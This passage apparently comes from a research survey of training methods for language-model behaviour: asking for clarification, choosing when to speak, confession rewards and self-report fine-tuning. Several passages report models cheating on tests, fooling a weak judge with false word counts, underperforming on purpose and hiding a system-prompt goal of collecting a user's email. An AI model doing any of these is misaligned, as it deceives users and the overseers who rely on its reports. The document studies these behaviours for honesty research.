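With CoSIR, all three models improved their average score on every task, though some gains were tiny. Qwen3-4B gained only 0.4 points on the separate-documents task, where scores varied by several points between runs. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following changed by less than one point. Both training methods used demonstrations, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the reward, and demonstrations achieved little when the reward was poorly targeted.

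None of the published behaviour measures counts questions directly. In the closest one, a language model judged conversations on three of the tasks and found that agents went ahead without needed clarification in 32.0% of them, down from 36.4%. In one example, the team had to name the Eminem album with vocals by the singer who made *Unapologetic*. Before training, the agent who knew the album never shared it, and the team gave the wrong answer. After training, the agent who knew that the singer was Rihanna wrote that it didn't know which Eminem album included her, and the teammate supplied the album. The example shows the intended behaviour, but the overall gains may come more from agents sharing facts than from asking for them.

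### Choosing when to speak

A model deciding whether to speak already produces both behaviours, sometimes speaking and sometimes staying silent, but it may be unable to choose the right moments. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied this with synthetic group conversations. At each decision point, Qwen3-8B read the conversation so far and decided whether an assistant should speak, for example to correct a wrong fact, or wait. Speaking was right at about 13% of the decision points in the dataset.

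Mendi and Bent trained the model with GRPO, having it reason before each decision. One version rewarded correct decisions, and another added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. The counts below are calculated from the error rates they report for 400 test decisions, 38 of which called for speaking. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each of the two choices and weights them equally.

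| Training | Spoke when needed (of 38) | Spoke when not needed (of 362) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
| Reward for correct decisions | 23 | 119 | 0.520 |
| The same reward with a reasoning bonus | 20 | 92 | 0.549 |
| Larger penalty for missed moments | 32 | 286 | 0.261 |
| Supervised decisions, no reasoning | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |

Reinforcement learning made the model speak more often, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. Rewarding correct decisions even raised the number of wrong ones from 106 to 134. Mendi and Bent treat the first three scores as equal because repeated runs with different random seeds varied by as much as those scores differed.

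Mendi and Bent blame the plateau in performance on groups without contrast. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight rollouts earned the same reward, so these groups gave GRPO no training signal, even when every rollout was wrong. To test this explanation, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for 250 iterations instead of 150. Groups without contrast fell to about 3 in 16, and they estimate that the usable gradient rose five- to tenfold, but performance levelled off at the same point.

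The result counts against assuming that a plateau always comes from missing contrast and that more varied rollouts will remove it. It also weakens Mendi and Bent's own explanation, which could hold only in a narrower form. The groups that still lack contrast may contain the moments that the model misjudges most confidently. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from one run, and they checked progress on only 60 decisions, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

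In the run with the larger penalty, a correct decision earned 1, a needless remark 0 and a missed moment −0.5. The model came to speak at most moments, whether or not they needed a remark, as expected from the policy gradient when a behaviour already appears in the rollouts. Making the model more selective is harder. If it can't tell which conversations need a remark, updates that favour speaking in some conversations and silence in others partly cancel, and mainly change how often it speaks.

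Supervised training on the correct decisions worked better, so the conversations contain enough information to choose well. But that model gave no reasons for its decisions, and its score fell to 0.367 when it had to reason first. Mendi and Bent also tried to preserve the reasoning by collecting the model's own reasoning that had led to correct decisions, then training the model only on the final decision. These examples contained only cases that the model already handled, and its score fell to 0.455, even with the usual proportion of moments that called for speaking.

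A trainer who lets the laptop assistant write its own demonstrations could meet the same limit. The added instruction has to make the assistant ask in cases it would otherwise get wrong. The trainer should also measure $p$ separately on requests with and without a budget. If $p$ rises equally on both, the assistant has learned to ask more often without learning when to ask.

### Confessions the model could already make

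OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward models for admitting misconduct. After answering a user, the model writes a report in response to a system message. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate judge rewards the report for honesty alone, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming test can therefore keep its reward for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

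OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the proportion of misconduct that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved in one case in ten.

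Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward. If a false report fools the judge half the time, an honest report earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. Honest reports are easy to support, because a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so. This explains why training should favour honest reports once both kinds appear among the rollouts, but not how the model comes to produce the first honest one.

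Confession training probably strengthened a behaviour that the model already produced. Before this training, GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well when researchers asked it to. The OpenAI team examined the mistaken confessions from before training and found none in which the model had deliberately left something out. The model also had little reason to lie in its confessions on the training tasks.

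Barak and colleagues' comparison of reports before and after training fits this account. Training changed the reports little for answers that contained no misconduct. For answers that did, the main change was that the reports more often named the instruction the model had broken, instead of expressing uncertainty. This is useful, but it may reflect more thorough checking rather than greater honesty.

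Another experiment seems to support confession training more strongly. OpenAI trained a model against a weak judge on writing tasks that set the number of words in each sentence. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, for example by printing false word counts after its sentences. Yet its confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. But OpenAI didn't repeat the run without the confession reward, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward.

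None of this shows that a confession reward would work on a model that always denies its errors. If every report in a group is the same denial, an accurate judge gives them all the same low score.

### Admitting errors the model never made

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) studied a model that lied. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a hidden goal in its system prompt, such as obtaining a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep the goal secret. When they asked about the goal directly, the model never admitted it. They then gave the model supervised training on short conversations about school-level facts, a method they call self-report fine-tuning. Each of 385 questions appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly.

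These 770 conversations never mention hidden goals, yet after training on them the model almost always admitted having a hidden goal and hardly ever claimed one when it had none. The F1 score for detecting hidden goals rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questioning recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

Most of the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues trained only on the admissions and left the false answers as context. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and questioning the model no longer recovered any details. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so it had little to learn from the admissions. Training on the first answers alone lowered that figure to 72%. In the one-logit model, the supervised update is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.01 at 99% and 0.28 at 72%. Training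 the model to give false answers may therefore have made its judgements unreliable, which training on the admissions then corrected.

In a 2026 forum post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li asked whether it matters which false answers the model learns to admit. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each question of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and kept the questions it answered correctly 40–80% of the time. They used these questions to build two training sets, one in which the false answers were errors GPT-4.1 had made and one in which they were wrong options it had never chosen. Each set had 1,188 examples from the same 594 questions, with the same format and the same wording for the admissions.

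They then put the models under pressure to conceal errors. The trainer supplied an answer as if the model had given it, and a system prompt told the model to argue for that answer and hide any mistake. They measured how much more often each model confessed after a wrong answer than after a right one. The difference was 48 percentage points for the model trained on errors it had never made. For the model trained on its own errors, it was 5 points, no better than for GPT-4.1 without this training. All the models confessed reliably when there was no pressure. On tasks with hidden goals, the model trained on errors it had never made again did much better.

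It also became much less reliable. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, a free-form version of this model was wrong 48% of the time, and the original method produced a similar error rate of 43%. The version trained on its own errors was wrong 11% of the time, close to the untrained model's 9% (although the post's introduction gives the untrained rate as essentially zero). A model that is wrong this often is no use as an assistant, but it may still be useful for auditing. Li and colleagues also had a separately trained model answer questions about conversations that ordinary GPT-4.1 had produced, and that model detected hidden goals almost as well but recovered fewer details.

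#### What could explain the difference

The two experiments' results need not conflict, because "on-policy" and "off-policy" refer to different moments. Li and colleagues say that the errors have to be on-policy, meaning that the model must learn to produce the false answers as well as admit them. Chaurasia and colleagues got better results with errors they call off-policy, meaning that the starting model didn't produce them before training. A false answer can fit both descriptions if the model only learns to produce it during training.

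The simplest explanation is that a model believes its own errors, so training it to call them false doesn't teach it to report what it believes. Li and colleagues found some support for this using questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong. Training the model to admit errors according to the true answers had little effect on hidden goals, but training it to reply according to its own mistaken beliefs restored much of the benefit.

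But belief doesn't fully explain the later result. Chaurasia and colleagues compared errors that GPT-4.1 gave in 13% of its samples on average with errors it gave in 65%, and the two sets transferred about equally badly. The model hadn't merely learned to reject its own answers, because it rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time, as often as the other model did. The source of an error is still hard to separate from the model's belief in it, since the model gives almost no credence to an answer it never chooses.

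Some of the apparent honesty may also come from disobedience to the system prompt. After Li and colleagues' training, the model followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. In both sets of tests, the instruction to conceal came from the system prompt, so a less obedient model would confess more. They think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

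In GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed, changing the errors had a large effect even though the admissions stayed the same. This narrow result doesn't show that demonstrations from another source generally teach better, because only the errors differed in origin. A trainer who wants a model to admit mistakes should therefore test it under pressure to hide them and on unfamiliar tasks, as well as on questions like those in training.

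### Reasons the reward leaves open

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a broader argument for why demonstrations with the same visible behaviour might generalise differently. Rewards depend on what a model does, but many motives can lead to the same action. The post uses "motives" to mean general features inside the model that affect its behaviour across many situations, not felt desires. A helpful model and one that only pretends to be helpful can give identical answers during training and behave differently later. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever motive accompanied the rewarded actions, and a trainer could influence which motives those are.

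Suppose the laptop assistant writes notes before replying, and two demonstrations contain the same question about the budget. The reason given in one set of notes is that any recommendation would be a guess without a budget, and in the other it is that the grader rewards questions. Both replies get the same reward, and GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so it strengthens the notes as well as the question. A model that learned the first reason might also ask about travel dates, while one that learned the second might ask only when a grader seems likely. This would be another case of reward selecting among policies that the demonstrations installed.

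The prediction is plausible but unproven. The post cites experiments in which training on correct outcomes still increased cheating when the reasoning contained thoughts about exploiting the test. In other experiments, a prompt that changed how the model understood its cheating also changed how the training generalised, without changing behaviour on the training tasks. The post calls this evidence "suggestive rather than decisive" because no experiment cleanly separated the effect of motives from that of actions.

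Written reasons may also have little to do with what drives a decision. When Mendi and Bent cut off the untrained model's reasoning halfway, 28% of its decisions changed, compared with 40% when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. The content of the reasoning mattered, but much of the effect came from disturbing the format. Rewarding decisions that depended on the reasoning didn't strengthen that dependence. Confessions can also leave out motives. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave the model a reason to underperform, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a high score. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline.

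A direct test would use two sets of demonstrations that differ only in the reason given in the notes, with identical questions and notes of equal length. After giving both models the same reinforcement learning on laptop requests, the trainer would measure how often each model asks about missing facts in travel and recipe requests, and how often it asks questions when nothing is missing. Each set would need several runs, because Mendi and Bent's results varied so much between seeds. Until someone runs this test, removing demonstrations whose notes mention the grader is an easy precaution.
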